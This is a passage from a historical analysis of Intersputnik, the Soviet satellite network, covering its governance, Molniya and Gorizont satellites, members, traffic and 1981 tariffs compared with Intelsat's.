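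One indication of Soviet control is that Intersputnik did not acquire its own satellites in the Soviet period. Article 5 of its founding agreement set out three stages. Members would experiment with free Soviet channels until the end of 1973, then lease channels on members' satellites. Commercial operation, with owned or leased satellites, would follow once the members considered it economically worthwhile. Veshchunov, who was Intersputnik's legal director, writes in *Lockheed Martin Intersputnik (LMI) as a Form of Commercialization* (1999) that the Board did not decide to acquire satellites for the organization until October 1993. In 1997 Intersputnik was still leasing satellites from Russia. Downing writes that under Article 4 Intersputnik owned the equipment in space, but the article also allowed leasing, and Intersputnik chose to lease.

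Moscow may have preferred this arrangement because it kept the others dependent. But the other members also had a good reason to accept it, since according to Downing the Soviet Union paid the whole initial cost of building, launching and maintaining the satellites. Poland or Cuba would have gained little by voting to spend its own money on a satellite when it could use a Soviet one. Twenty years of leasing is therefore consistent with both Soviet domination and a bargain that suited everybody.

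The Directorate was too small to do much to counter Soviet control. Downing cites a 1982 report that put its staff at about ten technicians, besides the Director-General and his deputy. They could arrange leases and coordinate broadcasts, but they could hardly have designed a satellite or checked what Soviet engineers said about costs. However, an organisation that only leased satellites did not need many people.

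The CIA also predicted that the members would "elect" a Soviet official as Director-General, using quotation marks to imply that the vote would be a formality. But the Board did have to elect the Director-General, and any four of its nine members could block the Soviet candidate. Even if the CIA's prediction was right, a Soviet Director-General would be ambiguous evidence of Soviet control, because the other members might have wanted someone with good contacts in the ministries that owned the satellites.

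One episode suggests that Moscow treated the network as its own. After an American-built Indian satellite failed in 1982, the Soviet Union gave India nearly a year of free access to one of the satellites that Intersputnik used. India was not a member, and under the treaty Intersputnik's Board set the conditions for outside users, yet Downing describes the offer as a Soviet gift. However, Moscow may have given away capacity that Intersputnik had not leased, in which case it would not have needed permission.

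The other episode took place at a 1983 conference in Tashkent, where the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Stukalin, claimed that new Soviet communication tariffs were saving developing countries many millions of dollars and urged other powers to follow the example. Downing took this as a reference to Intelsat. If Stukalin meant Intersputnik's tariffs, he was claiming Soviet credit for charges that the Board was supposed to set. But he may have meant other Soviet tariffs, so the remark is weak evidence of who set Intersputnik's tariffs.

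Equal votes may still have restrained Moscow somewhat. Moscow had promoted equal voting to developing countries as an alternative to American control, and an open quarrel with the Board would have damaged that claim. This gave the smaller members some bargaining power, at least over charges and channels, which mattered less to Moscow than its rockets did.

### The contrast with Intelsat

The United States also had great material control over Intelsat, through Comsat and NASA. But Intelsat's rules openly reflected this power by giving the United States a majority of the votes, so European governments could see its share and negotiate it down to the 40% cap.

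Intersputnik's members could not limit Soviet power by reducing the Soviet Union's share of the votes, which was already as small as possible. They would have had to ask for guaranteed launches or jointly owned satellites instead. The CIA described Intelsat's complicated structure as the product of hard-won compromises, and thought Intersputnik's simpler one was almost certainly mainly Soviet work. If so, the simplicity may be a sign that the smaller founders did not bargain very hard or had little to bargain with.

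Intelsat's weighted votes were less equal than Intersputnik's, but they may have matched its members' real power more closely. Because the United States could not take Intelsat's most important decisions alone, its partners' votes had practical value. In Intersputnik, eight members could outvote Moscow to approve a satellite, but they could not launch it without Moscow's help.

### Changes to the one-vote rule

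After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia took over its membership and reunified Germany continued East Germany's. Intersputnik now needed its own satellites to compete commercially, and the money had to come largely from telecommunications companies. In 1995, Hosková expected Intersputnik to adopt weighted voting like Intelsat's, since investors would want influence in proportion to their money. In November 1996, the Board approved an Operating Agreement for "Signatories", the companies or public agencies that would invest, and a protocol amending the treaty.

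The protocol kept one vote per state on the Board but changed the effect of the votes. Intersputnik's amended treaty requires two-thirds of the members who attend and vote, so absence no longer counts as opposition. Decisions bind every member, and a member that disagrees can avoid one only by leaving the organisation. Changes to Intersputnik's structure or main goals need the consent of all members, but a two-thirds vote decides whether a proposal counts as such a change. Articles 4 and 6 now allow Intersputnik to lease satellites from anyone and to hire outside contractors for launches. Under these rules, the eight states in the earlier example could have bound Moscow to their decision or bought a rocket elsewhere.

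The Board also lost most practical business, including satellites, budgets and charges, to a new Operations Committee. *«Интерспутник»* describes the original plan. Thirteen of the committee's seventeen seats would go to the Signatories with the largest capital shares, and the Board would fill the other four to balance the regions. Votes would be weighted by capital, up to 25% per seat. A decision would need the support of at least half the members present and voting, and those supporters would have to hold at least two-thirds of all the weighted votes. A Signatory at the 25% limit would therefore have needed allies holding more than 8.3% of the votes to block a decision on the weighted count.

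However, the limit applied to each seat, and a state could appoint several Signatories. Two companies from one country, each with 25%, would have held half the votes and could have blocked any decision. In January 1995 Cuba asked for a rule of one seat per country. Most members rejected this and decided that capital alone would determine who got the thirteen seats.

The members also argued over how to treat states that did not accept the protocol. Poland proposed treating them as having left, while Germany proposed letting them remain under the 1971 terms. Germany's proposal prevailed. It was easier to reconcile with the old Article 24, under which an amendment bound only the states that accepted it. These disputes are better evidence of real bargaining than anything in the treaty, but they took place after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and *«Интерспутник»* does not say how Russia voted.

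The protocol took effect only on 4 November 2002, according to the *Signatories* page on Intersputnik's website. Weighted voting had disappeared by 2019 at the latest. In the version of the Operating Agreement published by Intersputnik (2019), every Signatory sits on the committee and has one vote. Changes to the capital or to the agreement itself need two-thirds of the Signatories present and voting, and other decisions need half. Dividends still follow capital shares. Intersputnik had returned to something like the arrangement of 1971, in which members had equal votes despite unequal financial stakes. However, a state may still appoint more than one Signatory, so countries do not necessarily have equal votes.

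Control over resources also became more dispersed, as small states came to hold orbital positions that Intersputnik needed. Satellites in geostationary orbit need internationally registered positions, and Veshchunov explains that only states, not international organisations, could hold these. By mid-1999 Belarus had provided thirteen positions for Intersputnik's use, Ukraine three, and Cuba and Mongolia two each.

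The American aerospace company Lockheed Martin became another important owner when it formed a joint venture with Intersputnik in 1997. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that Lockheed Martin would pay for the first satellite and that a Russian Proton rocket would launch it. The Russian space centre Khrunichev, which builds the Proton, later received non-voting shares in the venture and a voting seat on its board of directors.

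Russia has kept an important place in Intersputnik's management. In June 2024 a Cuban vice minister succeeded an Azerbaijani official as chair of the Board (Intersputnik, 2024). But Evgeny Buydinov, a deputy head of the Russian Satellite Communications Company, chaired the Operations Committee, according to Intersputnik's *Information Message* (2024). The committee elects its chair for a three-year term, with no limit on re-election.

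## How Intersputnik's satellites and earth stations worked

Intersputnik began as an extension of a network that the Soviet Union had built for its own television. In November 1967, for the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, a chain of ground stations named Orbita began receiving Moscow's programmes by satellite. Many stood east of the Urals, where few cables or radio relays could carry a television picture. The CIA's *Recent Trends in Soviet Satellite Communications* (1970) described Orbita as the world's first domestic satellite television system, and counted 20 stations at the end of 1967 and 29 by mid-1970. These stations could only receive a single television channel. An international network needed stations that could also transmit and carry telephone calls, and only Moscow and Vladivostok had them.

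### From a Moscow studio to Havana or Ulaanbaatar

A programme for Cuba first travelled overland from the Moscow studio to an earth station. Downing names two, at Vladimir and Dubna, both well outside Moscow. At the station, a transmitter put the picture and sound onto a radio wave of about 6 gigahertz (six billion cycles a second), and a large dish focused the wave into a narrow beam aimed at the satellite.

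The signal was extremely faint when it reached the satellite. The satellite's transponder amplified it, shifted it to about 4 gigahertz and sent it back down. Without the change of frequency, the satellite's own transmitter would have drowned out the incoming signal. The outgoing signal was not strong either. *The Current Status of Russian/CIS Communication Satellites* (Ninas, 1994) gives a rated power of 40 watts for Molniya-3, one of the models Intersputnik used.

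In Cuba another dish collected the signal, a receiver recovered the picture, and the national television network broadcast it. The signal took about a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite and back down. The Cuban station, Caribe, also had equipment for removing the soundtrack from a videotape, so broadcasters could dub a programme before showing it.

The route to Ulaanbaatar worked in the same way, but Mongolia's first station could only receive. It was an ordinary Orbita station, which Soviet builders finished within nine months of breaking ground in April 1969. Moscow had promised Cuba a station in about 1965, but the two governments did not sign a written agreement until January 1970. The agreement provided for a station that could both send and receive, and could handle telephone and telegraph traffic.

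### The Molniya orbit

Intersputnik's first satellites were Molniyas, which went round the Earth twice a day in a long, narrow ellipse. The size of the ellipse follows from Kepler's third law, under which the cube of a satellite's mean distance from the Earth's centre is proportional to the square of its period. A geostationary satellite takes 24 hours and orbits about 42,150 km from the centre, which is its height of 35,780 km plus the Earth's radius of 6,370 km. Halving the period divides the distance by the cube root of four:

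42,150 / 1.587 ≈ 26,560 km.

The full length of the ellipse is twice this, or 53,120 km. If the low point is 500 km above the ground, it is 6,870 km from the centre. The high point must then be

53,120 − 6,870 = 46,250 km

from the centre, or about 39,900 km above the ground.

A satellite slows down as it climbs. In this orbit, it moves at about 10 km per second at its lowest point and 1.5 km per second at its highest. Soviet engineers put the lowest point far south, so the satellite crossed the southern hemisphere in under an hour and spent the other eleven hours of each orbit north of the equator.

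The tilt of the orbit kept its high point in the north. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns an elliptical orbit within its own plane, which would eventually move the high point south. The rate of turning is proportional to 5cos²i − 1, where i is the angle between the orbit and the equator. This is zero when i is about 63.4 degrees, and the Molniyas flew at 63 to 65 degrees.

The Earth makes half a turn during each orbit, so the satellite's highest point alternated between the Soviet Union and North America. Moscow could use both passes, because a satellite high above northern Canada is visible from Moscow across the pole. Havana could use only the North American pass.

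According to Ninas, each satellite gave at least eight hours of service a day, so three could cover all 24 hours if they arrived at eight-hour intervals. In 1969 the Soviet Union spaced the satellites more closely, so that three were usually above the horizon at once instead of two. The CIA thought continuous coverage of the Soviet Union required at least two satellites, but it reported three or four in use, since some were likely to fail.

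The stations' dishes had to follow each satellite across the sky. A 12-metre dish receiving at 4 gigahertz has a beam about 0.4 degrees wide, a little less than the width of the full Moon. A Molniya satellite appeared almost still at its high point, but near the start and end of the hours when it was usable, it would have left a fixed beam within minutes. When one satellite sank too low, the dish had to turn to the next.

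*Reimagining Media Historiographies and Satellite Technologies in Bulgaria* (Parks and Velkova, 2026) describes how one station managed this. The Bulgarian station south of Sofia opened in 1977 with a 12-metre dish, which staff adjusted with a hand crank in the first years. Parks and Velkova call it the third Intersputnik station in the world. That is probably wrong, since Downing lists stations in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Mongolia and Cuba, as well as the two Soviet ones, by the beginning of 1977.

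### North and south

The choice of this unusual orbit has two plausible and compatible explanations. The CIA thought a main reason was its excellent coverage of northern latitudes. *Russian communications satellites*, a history on the spaceflight website RussianSpaceWeb, emphasises the limited power of Soviet rockets in the early 1960s, when the design bureau OKB-1 was looking for an orbit that took less energy to reach.

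Molniya satellites had a considerable advantage in the north, where they passed almost overhead. A geostationary satellite stays above the equator, so it appears lower in the sky the farther north the observer is. At Norilsk, a Siberian city at 69 degrees north that had an Orbita station, it is never more than about 12 degrees above the horizon, where hills or buildings can easily block it.

This orbit gave poorer coverage in the south. From a height of 39,900 km, a satellite is above the horizon only for places within about 82 degrees of the point beneath it. That point was at about 63 degrees north, so the limit on the same meridian was about 19 degrees south. The limit moved further south as the satellite descended, but Buenos Aires, at 35 degrees south, was out of reach throughout the eight useful hours.

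In 1972 the CIA concluded that most of Asia, Africa and South America would need a geostationary satellite. This was sound for southern Africa and much of South America but seems too sweeping for Asia, because a Molniya satellite high over Siberia would have been well above the horizon at Delhi. However, an Indian station would have needed a tracking dish and could have used only every other pass.

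### From Molniya to Gorizont

Intersputnik must have used Molniya-2 satellites first, unless its members used no satellites at all during the experimental stage laid down in the treaty. Some accounts name Molniya-3 instead, but the Soviet Union did not launch one until November 1974, almost a year after that stage ended. In 1972 the CIA, citing an article in the Soviet technical journal *Radio*, reported that the first stage would rely entirely on Molniya-2, which had first flown in November 1971. Molniya-3 soon replaced Molniya-2, which was last launched in February 1977, about when the Bulgarian station opened.

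Molniya-1 satellites could probably relay colour television, since four Orbita stations working with them, including those at Alma-Ata and Ashkhabad, had switched to colour by 1970. Ninas, however, writes that Molniya-3 was the first of the series that could do so.

Moscow had meant to move to geostationary satellites much earlier. In 1969 it announced one named Statsionar, with a probable launch date of December 1970. The CIA thought Moscow wanted such satellites because they lasted longer than those in elliptical orbits, which would save money, and because no other kind could connect the Soviet Union with most of the Third World. But the only Soviet rocket powerful enough to launch one, a version of the Proton, had failed repeatedly in tests, and the agency doubted that Moscow would meet its date.

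Statsionar had still not flown in May 1972. By then the Soviets planned to put it over the Indian Ocean at 60 degrees east, instead of between 75 and 85 degrees. From there it would have covered Western Europe, Africa and nearly all of Asia. Cuba was far beyond the satellite's horizon, so it would have continued to use Molniya-2.

According to RussianSpaceWeb, the first Soviet satellite reached geostationary orbit in March 1974, nine years after Early Bird. Two series, Raduga and Ekran, followed in 1975 and 1976, mainly for Soviet military and domestic use. Intersputnik's geostationary satellite was the Gorizont. The first one was launched into the wrong orbit in December 1978, and the first successful launch was in July 1979, so accounts that say Intersputnik moved to Gorizont in 1978 must be wrong. Its members waited about ten years for the type of satellite that Moscow had announced in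 1969.

By this time "Statsionar" was the name of a numbered series of orbital positions, which different satellites filled in turn. Downing puts the three Gorizonts that Intersputnik used at 14 degrees west, 53 degrees east and 140 degrees east. RussianSpaceWeb's page on Gorizont places one of the satellites for the 1980 Moscow Olympics at 4 degrees west, but its list of reserved positions includes 14 degrees west and not 4, so the 4 is probably a misprint for 14. The geometry also supports 14 degrees west. At 4 degrees west, the satellite would have been only about 2 degrees above the horizon at Havana, too low for a dependable link. At 14 degrees west, it was about 11 degrees up at Havana and 12 at Moscow, which was low but usable.

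The satellite at 53 degrees east could connect Moscow with Ulaanbaatar. The satellite at 140 degrees east was below Moscow's horizon, so programmes from Moscow needed another link to reach it. The three satellites together covered every major inhabited region except central and western North America. In late 1999, Satellite Today (1999) still listed Gorizonts at 53 and 140 degrees east, and a newer Russian satellite at 14 degrees west.

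The stations no longer had to switch between satellites, but they still had to move their dishes a little. Controllers kept the Gorizont's orbit within 2 degrees of the equator, so the satellite could move up to 2 degrees north and south each day, which is several times the width of a 12-metre dish's beam. In Bulgaria, a motor eventually made these corrections automatically by turning the crank that staff had once turned by hand.

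### The technical gap with Intelsat

The Soviet figures in the table come from the CIA and RussianSpaceWeb.

| | Soviet system | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite in geostationary orbit | 1974 | 1965 |
| Voice capacity of the first satellite model | 60 two-way calls (Molniya-1) | 240 circuits (Early Bird) |
| Network in May 1972 | One prototype Intersputnik satellite under test | Seven working satellites and more than 50 earth stations |
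| Voice capacity of a satellite introduced around 1980 | 800 to 1,000 channels (Gorizont) | About 12,000 circuits (Intelsat V) |
| Usual satellite lifetime, 1983 | About 2 years | 6 to 7 years (average for Western satellites) |
| Cost of a station that could send and receive, 1970 | $2.5 to 3 million | $4 to 6 million |

Time magazine reported in the late 1960s that the planned Intersputnik satellite would weigh over 1,000 pounds, about four times as much as Intelsat's newest model. The Gorizont weighed more than two tonnes and had eight transponders, making it the first Soviet civilian communications satellite with more than one. Intersputnik had to share these transponders with Soviet domestic television, telephone calls, ships at sea and the transmission of newspaper pages to distant printers. In the mid-1980s, Intersputnik's network could carry four to eight hours of television a day.

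Frequency accounted for part of the early gap. Molniya-1 worked between 0.8 and 1 gigahertz, where it had too little bandwidth to relay television and many calls at once. Molniya-2 and its successors used 4 to 6 gigahertz, as Intelsat did. This gave them more channels and made it easier for many earth stations to share one satellite.

The change also made it easier to work with Intelsat. In December 1965, COMSAT's material for a White House working group already included a paper on whether one earth station could serve both systems (COMSAT, 1965). The CIA estimated that about 40% of the new Soviet bandwidth overlapped with Intelsat's. It thought the choice was shrewd because Moscow could either cooperate with Intelsat or keep to the other 60% and operate alone.

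The short life of Soviet satellites was a more lasting weakness. The Soviet Union put fourteen Molniya-1s into orbit between April 1965 and June 1970, and probably only the latest four or five still worked. The CIA attributed this mainly to poor quality control and the Van Allen belts, zones of intense radiation that the satellites crossed on every orbit. It estimated that each successful Molniya-1 would have cost $33 million at American prices, including $20 million for the rocket. Failures and replacements made the satellites and their launches by far the most expensive part of the system.

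Soviet satellites in geostationary orbit avoided the repeated crossings of the belts, but they were still short-lived. The Gorizont had a design life of only three years. RussianSpaceWeb's launch list shows satellites going to the position at 53 degrees east in December 1979, March 1982 and November 1983, or roughly one every two years. The CIA (1983) also gave two years as the usual lifetime, against six or seven for Western satellites. At those rates, keeping one position filled for twelve years would have taken six Soviet satellites or two Western ones.

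By 1999, six of the eleven satellites belonging to Russia's state operator had outlasted their planned lifetimes. This may mean the later ones were better built, but the operator was also short of replacements because lack of money had repeatedly delayed the last Gorizont.

The Soviet system compared better in its earth stations. Downing writes that Soviet satellites had very large transponders, which made the stations much cheaper to build than Intelsat's. A stronger signal from the satellite allows a smaller dish. Intelsat's standard dishes were then about 30 metres across, with roughly six times the area of a 12-metre dish. The Gorizont could deliver television to simple 2.5-metre dishes. The CIA's 1970 estimates also show lower costs for Soviet stations, but they cover the first ones, which handled far less traffic than Intelsat's. The Orbita stations were cheaper still, at $1 million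 to $1.5 million, but they could not transmit.

Algeria's earth station, which began working with Intersputnik's satellites in 1979, contained mostly Western equipment. The CIA thought this made it more compact, more reliable and easier to service than Soviet equipment would have, and noted that Soviet suppliers had subcontracted work on ground terminals to Japanese firms. Intersputnik's users therefore relied on Soviet industry for satellites, but not necessarily for earth stations.

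The gap with Intelsat mattered most for telephone traffic, because countries wanted thousands of circuits to many destinations. Television exchange was less affected, since one reliable channel could carry the evening news to every station in range. The Soviet Union had first used its satellites for television at home, and they were good enough to do the same job for its allies.

### The three stages

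The first of the treaty's three stages, the experiments on free Soviet channels, was due to finish at the end of 1973. Most members had probably done little by then, because the treaty had been in force for less than eighteen months and in mid-1972 Mongolia was the only Soviet partner known to have an earth station. The CIA expected most members to have one by 1975.

Intersputnik became a working network in the second stage, when it used leased Soviet channels. Most of the founders opened their stations during the 1970s, and Intersputnik had a television tariff by 1981.

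The third stage was commercial operation. According to the CIA, the Board accepted a protocol on the transition to this stage at a meeting in Sofia in November 1982, ten years after the treaty came into force.

The treaty did not require Intersputnik to own satellites even in the third stage, commercial operation, so Intersputnik entered that stage in the 1980s with the same leased Gorizonts it had used in the second.

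## Who used Intersputnik, for what and at what price

Intersputnik had nine members at the end of 1972, all of them founders, and fourteen in 1984. The list of ratifications that the United Nations registered in 1973 has only eight names, but a UN notice of 1986 shows that Romania had also ratified the treaty, on 21 September 1972.

The same notice records that South Yemen joined in May 1980, Afghanistan in October 1981, Laos in November 1981 and North Korea in November 1983. It gives no date for Vietnam, which was a member by 1984. All five had communist or pro-Soviet governments, and Afghanistan joined less than two years after Soviet troops invaded it.

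### Members and users

A state could join Intersputnik without having an earth station, and non-members could also use the satellites. Article 16 of the treaty distributed channels among members according to their needs and let Intersputnik lease any surplus to non-members, who paid but had no vote. *Competition and Cooperation in Satellite Communication* (Downing, 1984), an earlier version of Downing's survey, describes the situation in November 1984.

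| | Working link | No working link |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Laos, Mongolia, Poland, Soviet Union, Vietnam | North Korea, Romania, South Yemen (planned) |
| Non-members | Algeria, Iraq | Cambodia, Nicaragua, Syria (all planned) |

Romania still had no link twelve years after ratifying the treaty. Reports named Libya, Angola, Mozambique, Madagascar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia as future users, but Downing could not confirm this.

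In a December 1983 study, the CIA credited Intersputnik with attracting Algeria, Angola, Grenada, Iraq, Libya and Nicaragua, but most of the six were probably prospects rather than users. The caption to a map in the same study lists Algeria as the only non-member user, and adds that other developing countries were planning to use the system or were building stations.

All of the six except Grenada already belonged to Intelsat. The Dutch government's treaty database lists Algeria and Nicaragua as parties from February 1973, Iraq from June 1973, Libya from 1975 and Angola from 1977. Afghanistan and Vietnam also belonged to both organisations. Intelsat's consultation rule did not prevent its members from using a second system.

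### The size of the two networks

Intelsat had 83 members in 1972 and 108 in early 1984. Intersputnik's membership grew faster in percentage terms, by 56% against 30%, but Intelsat's lead widened from 74 members to 94.

Intersputnik's founders, however, stayed out of Intelsat for a long time. Romania joined in 1990, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Cuba only in 2000. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, from a 1989 report for a US Senate committee, states that the Soviet Union, East Germany and North Korea were the only members of the International Telecommunication Union that had not joined Intelsat. This must be wrong, since the treaty record shows that none of Intersputnik's nine founders had joined by then.

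Intelsat also served countries that were not members. The CIA put the total at more than 120 in 1983, while Downing gives nearly 170, perhaps because his figure includes dependent territories. Even on the lower figure, Intelsat could in principle connect

120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140

pairs of countries. Intersputnik's thirteen working links allowed 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, about a ninetieth as many. Many of Intelsat's pairs would have had little to say to each other, and not all of them had a direct circuit, but a telephone company choosing between the two networks could not ignore a difference of this size.

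Comparable traffic figures for Intersputnik and Intelsat are not available. Intersputnik carried four to eight hours of television a day, or 1,460 to 2,920 hours a year. Downing found no account of its telephone traffic in Western or Eastern sources, so the only guide is capacity. Intelsat had about five times as many satellites, and its newest model could carry at least twelve times as many calls as a Gorizont.

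### What the satellites carried

Intersputnik's main known business was television exchange. Eastern Europe's broadcasters shared programmes through Intervision, which an international broadcasting organisation ran from Prague. By the early 1980s Intersputnik handled about 40% of Intervision's transmissions, and cables and ground radio relays presumably carried the rest.

Downing reproduces a typical day's schedule, apparently as received in Cuba. It began at one in the afternoon with half an hour of news film in English from UPITN, a Western television news agency. News from the member countries followed, then a Czechoslovak feed in Spanish for Cuba and an hour of Hungarian entertainment. The evening news from Moscow came on after an hour of test pattern. The rest of the evening was mostly sport, dancing, music and films from Eastern Europe. From nine o'clock the channel went back to the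 test pattern, unless Cuba wanted it for news, cartoons or Western films.

In the daily news exchange, editors in each capital offered their film to the others, speaking Russian over a separate sound line. The average item lasted about a minute. Only about 5% of the items came from Vietnam, Angola, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Afghanistan and similar countries, so the developing countries on the network mostly received other countries' news.

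The socialist broadcasters also wanted Western material much more than Western broadcasters wanted theirs. In 1981 Intervision took 5,440 of the 6,410 items offered by Eurovision, the Western European exchange, while Eurovision took only 415 of the 5,395 that Intervision offered. A Soviet broadcasting official blamed political prejudice, though Western editors would probably have said that the items were dull. Either way, a cheap channel did not create Western demand for the socialist countries' material.

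Political ceremonies took up a good deal of airtime. Intersputnik relayed the 1979 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Havana, the 1981 congresses of the Soviet and Mongolian ruling parties (Downing misdates the Soviet one to 1979) and Vietnam's award of its Gold Star to Leonid Brezhnev and two of his colleagues. Space flights were more popular. In 1980 Cubans followed the flight of their compatriot Arnaldo Tamayo Méndez, the first Latin American in space.

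The largest single event was the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Soviet television sent 460 transmissions, totalling 820 hours, to more than thirty countries. Downing writes that many of the transmissions went through Intersputnik, but most of the receiving countries must have used other routes, since only thirteen countries had Intersputnik links even in 1984. Soviet technicians and their Vietnamese assistants worked two shifts a day to finish a station near Hanoi in time for the Games, though it was not due until 1982. Afghanistan also hurried to get a station working in time. Technicians in Cuba, which already had a station, worked seventeen hours a day during the Games.

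Intersputnik also carried some data. Cuba used an Intersputnik satellite to consult Comecon's scientific databases. Telephone calls were part of the system from the start, but the Soviet network on the ground limited them. Zhukov and Veshchunov (1994) recall in *Intersputnik: Developing Legal Basis of Activity* that the Soviet republics mostly had to reach other countries through an international exchange in Moscow, whose limited capacity caused long delays. More satellite channels would not have increased the exchange's capacity.

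### Military use

In 1972 the CIA expected Intersputnik to improve the Warsaw Pact's military communications by giving Soviet commanders in Eastern Europe their own satellite circuits. Neither Downing's survey nor the CIA's 1983 study describes any military traffic. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because Downing was interested in television and worked from published sources, while the CIA's study concerned commercial sales and is only partly public.

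Military traffic on a Gorizont satellite would not necessarily have been Intersputnik traffic. One Soviet satellite carried Intersputnik's programmes, the Olympic broadcasts and the emergency "hotline" between Moscow and Washington. The Soviet armed forces could lease or take channels on such a satellite without involving an organisation in which Cuba and Mongolia had votes. They also had the Raduga satellites. They therefore had little reason to use Intersputnik, and the CIA's prediction remains unconfirmed.

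### The television tariffs of 1981

Downing published the charges for a television picture in 1981, in gold francs, an accounting unit that telephone administrations used to settle international bills. One gold franc was worth about 39 US cents that year.

| | Intelsat | Intersputnik |
|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 2,500 | 990 |
| Each further minute | 78 | 28.2 |
| One hour | 6,400 | 2,400 |

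The hourly figures follow from the other two rows. Intelsat's is

2,500 + 50 × 78 = 6,400,

and Intersputnik's is

990 + 50 × 28.2 = 2,400.

An hour on Intersputnik cost 37.5% as much as an hour on Intelsat, or about $900 compared with $2,500. The saving was slightly smaller for a short news item, because both organisations charged for at least ten minutes.

This is a larger discount than the treaty seems to allow. Article 16 required the Board to set its rates "at the average world level". Intelsat carried so much of the world's satellite traffic that the average is unlikely to have been far below Intelsat's price. The Board either interpreted the article very freely or ignored it. In 1983 the CIA cautiously judged that the Soviet Union was already undercutting Intelsat considerably. The published tariff confirms this, at least for television.

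Downing's table lists the charge as being for a "ground-station vision-channel", which apparently means only the picture link between the earth stations. The sound channel and the line between the station and the studio would therefore have cost extra. It is unclear whether each receiving station paid or only one party to the transmission did.

The tariff did not cover the earth stations, which members built themselves, or the satellites, which the Soviet Union paid for. A rough calculation suggests that the Soviet Union could have recovered little of its spending from television. At 2,400 gold francs an hour, 2,920 hours a year would have brought in about seven million gold francs, or $2.7 million. This would have risen to $27 million if ten stations had each paid the full rate for every programme. Even a single Molniya-1, a much smaller satellite than the Gorizont, would have cost $33 million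 by the CIA's estimate. Telephone leases would have added some revenue, and Intersputnik did not have to cover the whole cost of a Gorizont, because the Soviet Union used most of the satellite's capacity itself. But the price could be so low only because Moscow was not trying to recover its initial spending.

### Loans and free stations

A low tariff was of little use to a country without a suitable earth station. In August 1982 Maurice Bishop, the prime minister of Grenada, announced that the Soviet Union had offered a loan at 3% interest to finance one.

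Such a loan could matter more than the tariff. Suppose a country sends a half-hour news programme by satellite every day. Under the 1981 tariffs, this would cost 4,060 gold francs a day through Intelsat and 1,554 through Intersputnik. Using Intersputnik would therefore save the country about 915,000 gold francs a year, or some $350,000. Suppose it also borrowed $3 million for a new station, the top of the CIA's 1970 range for a Soviet station that could send and receive. At 3%, the first year's interest would be $90,000. At 12%, a low commercial rate for 1982, it would be $360,000, more than the tariff saving.

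A country that already had an Intelsat station therefore had little financial reason to build another for Intersputnik unless the Soviet Union subsidised it. Grenada was different because it belonged to neither organisation. But it had fewer than 100,000 people and was unlikely to send half an hour of television abroad every day, so politics must have mattered more to both sides than the tariff. A coup and an American invasion ended Bishop's revolution in October 1983, and Downing does not list Grenada among Intersputnik's current or planned users a year later.

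Other countries received their stations as part of Soviet aid, sometimes with programmes included. The Laotian minister of propaganda, information and culture thanked Moscow in 1982 for a station that would contribute to "socialist transformation" and to friendship between the two countries. Such aid helps explain why Intersputnik's newcomers were mostly poor states that already depended on Moscow.

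### What each country gained

Cuba and Mongolia gained more than the other founders. Cuba was across the Atlantic from its allies and was not a member of Intelsat, though Downing writes that it had access to both systems. Intersputnik gave it a regular live connection with those allies, and a channel for its own broadcasts when one was free. Mongolia got Soviet television, and later exchanged programmes with countries thousands of kilometres away.

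The Eastern European members gained less, because they could already exchange programmes over land. The satellites mainly gave them links to distant partners such as Cuba and Vietnam. But some of the equipment remained valuable after the Soviet bloc collapsed. According to Parks and Velkova, the Bulgarian station is now a commercial business whose customers have included Disney, SpaceX and the European satellite operator Eutelsat.

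Vietnam, Laos and Afghanistan got stations they probably could not have afforded on commercial terms. Vietnam and Afghanistan could have applied for service through Intelsat as members, but Intelsat did not provide Soviet technicians or Soviet credit. Algeria and Iraq kept their places in Intelsat and gained a cheaper second route, useful for contact with Moscow and its allies. The tariff evidence suggests they could save money on television, but neither Downing nor the CIA reports how much the two countries used Intersputnik.

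North Korea's and Romania's membership is harder to explain, since they had votes but no working link. Contributions to the common fund depended on use, so membership cost little until a state began to use the channels. Joining may also have been easier than refusing.

The Soviet Union paid most of the costs and received little money in return. It gained a foreign audience and the prestige of offering its own satellites to other countries. The CIA thought that Moscow also hoped to earn hard currency and open markets for other Soviet products. The Soviet Union needed satellites for its own territory and would have borne much of the system's cost even without Intersputnik, so sharing the spare channels on generous terms cost it relatively little.

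### The CIA's forecast

The CIA's 1972 memorandum was largely right to predict that Intersputnik would be a regional system with little chance of competing seriously with Intelsat. It also predicted that television exchange would be the main civilian use. In 1984 Intersputnik had thirteen working links, almost all its members were socialist states, and television was the only service that outsiders could describe in any detail.

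The word "regional" was less apt, since by 1984 the network stretched from Havana to Hanoi and included Algiers and Baghdad. Its limits were political rather than geographical, which the CIA had not quite foreseen. The agency had based its forecast on Intersputnik's late start and the poor southern coverage of satellites in elliptical orbits. Geostationary Gorizont satellites largely solved the coverage problem after 1979, and Intersputnik gained several members and users, but it remained very small, so coverage had not been the main obstacle. The late start mattered more, because by the time Intersputnik could reach Africa and Latin America, most countries there had joined Intelsat and had equipment and partners on that network.

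The CIA expected most and perhaps all members to have a working earth station by 1975, but Downing's list for the beginning of 1977 still lacks three of the Soviet Union's eight partners.

### Four meanings of "rival"

Intersputnik could have rivalled Intelsat in several ways. Customers could have used it instead of Intelsat for the same job. Its existence could have helped countries get better terms from Intelsat, even if they never used Intersputnik. It could have been an independent reserve that would keep working if Intelsat refused service. Or it could have been mainly a political symbol, showing that the socialist countries had a system of their own.

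Intersputnik had some success as a substitute for Intelsat among its own members, who sent television over Soviet satellites that they might otherwise have sent over Intelsat's or not at all. But it did not draw members away from Intelsat. The treaty database lists no state leaving Intelsat before Bulgaria in 2012, long after Intelsat's privatisation. A price cut of more than 60% could not make up for a network that reached about a tenth as many countries. Intelsat's size was less of an advantage on routes to the Soviet Union. In December 1989 the American telephone company AT&T proposed using Intersputnik for calls between the United States and the Soviet Union, where traffic had risen by more than 140% in two years and demand still far exceeded capacity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Wants to Use Soviet Satellite* (1989), this could have tripled the available capacity. However,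 AT&T wanted to add Intersputnik to its existing circuits, not replace them.

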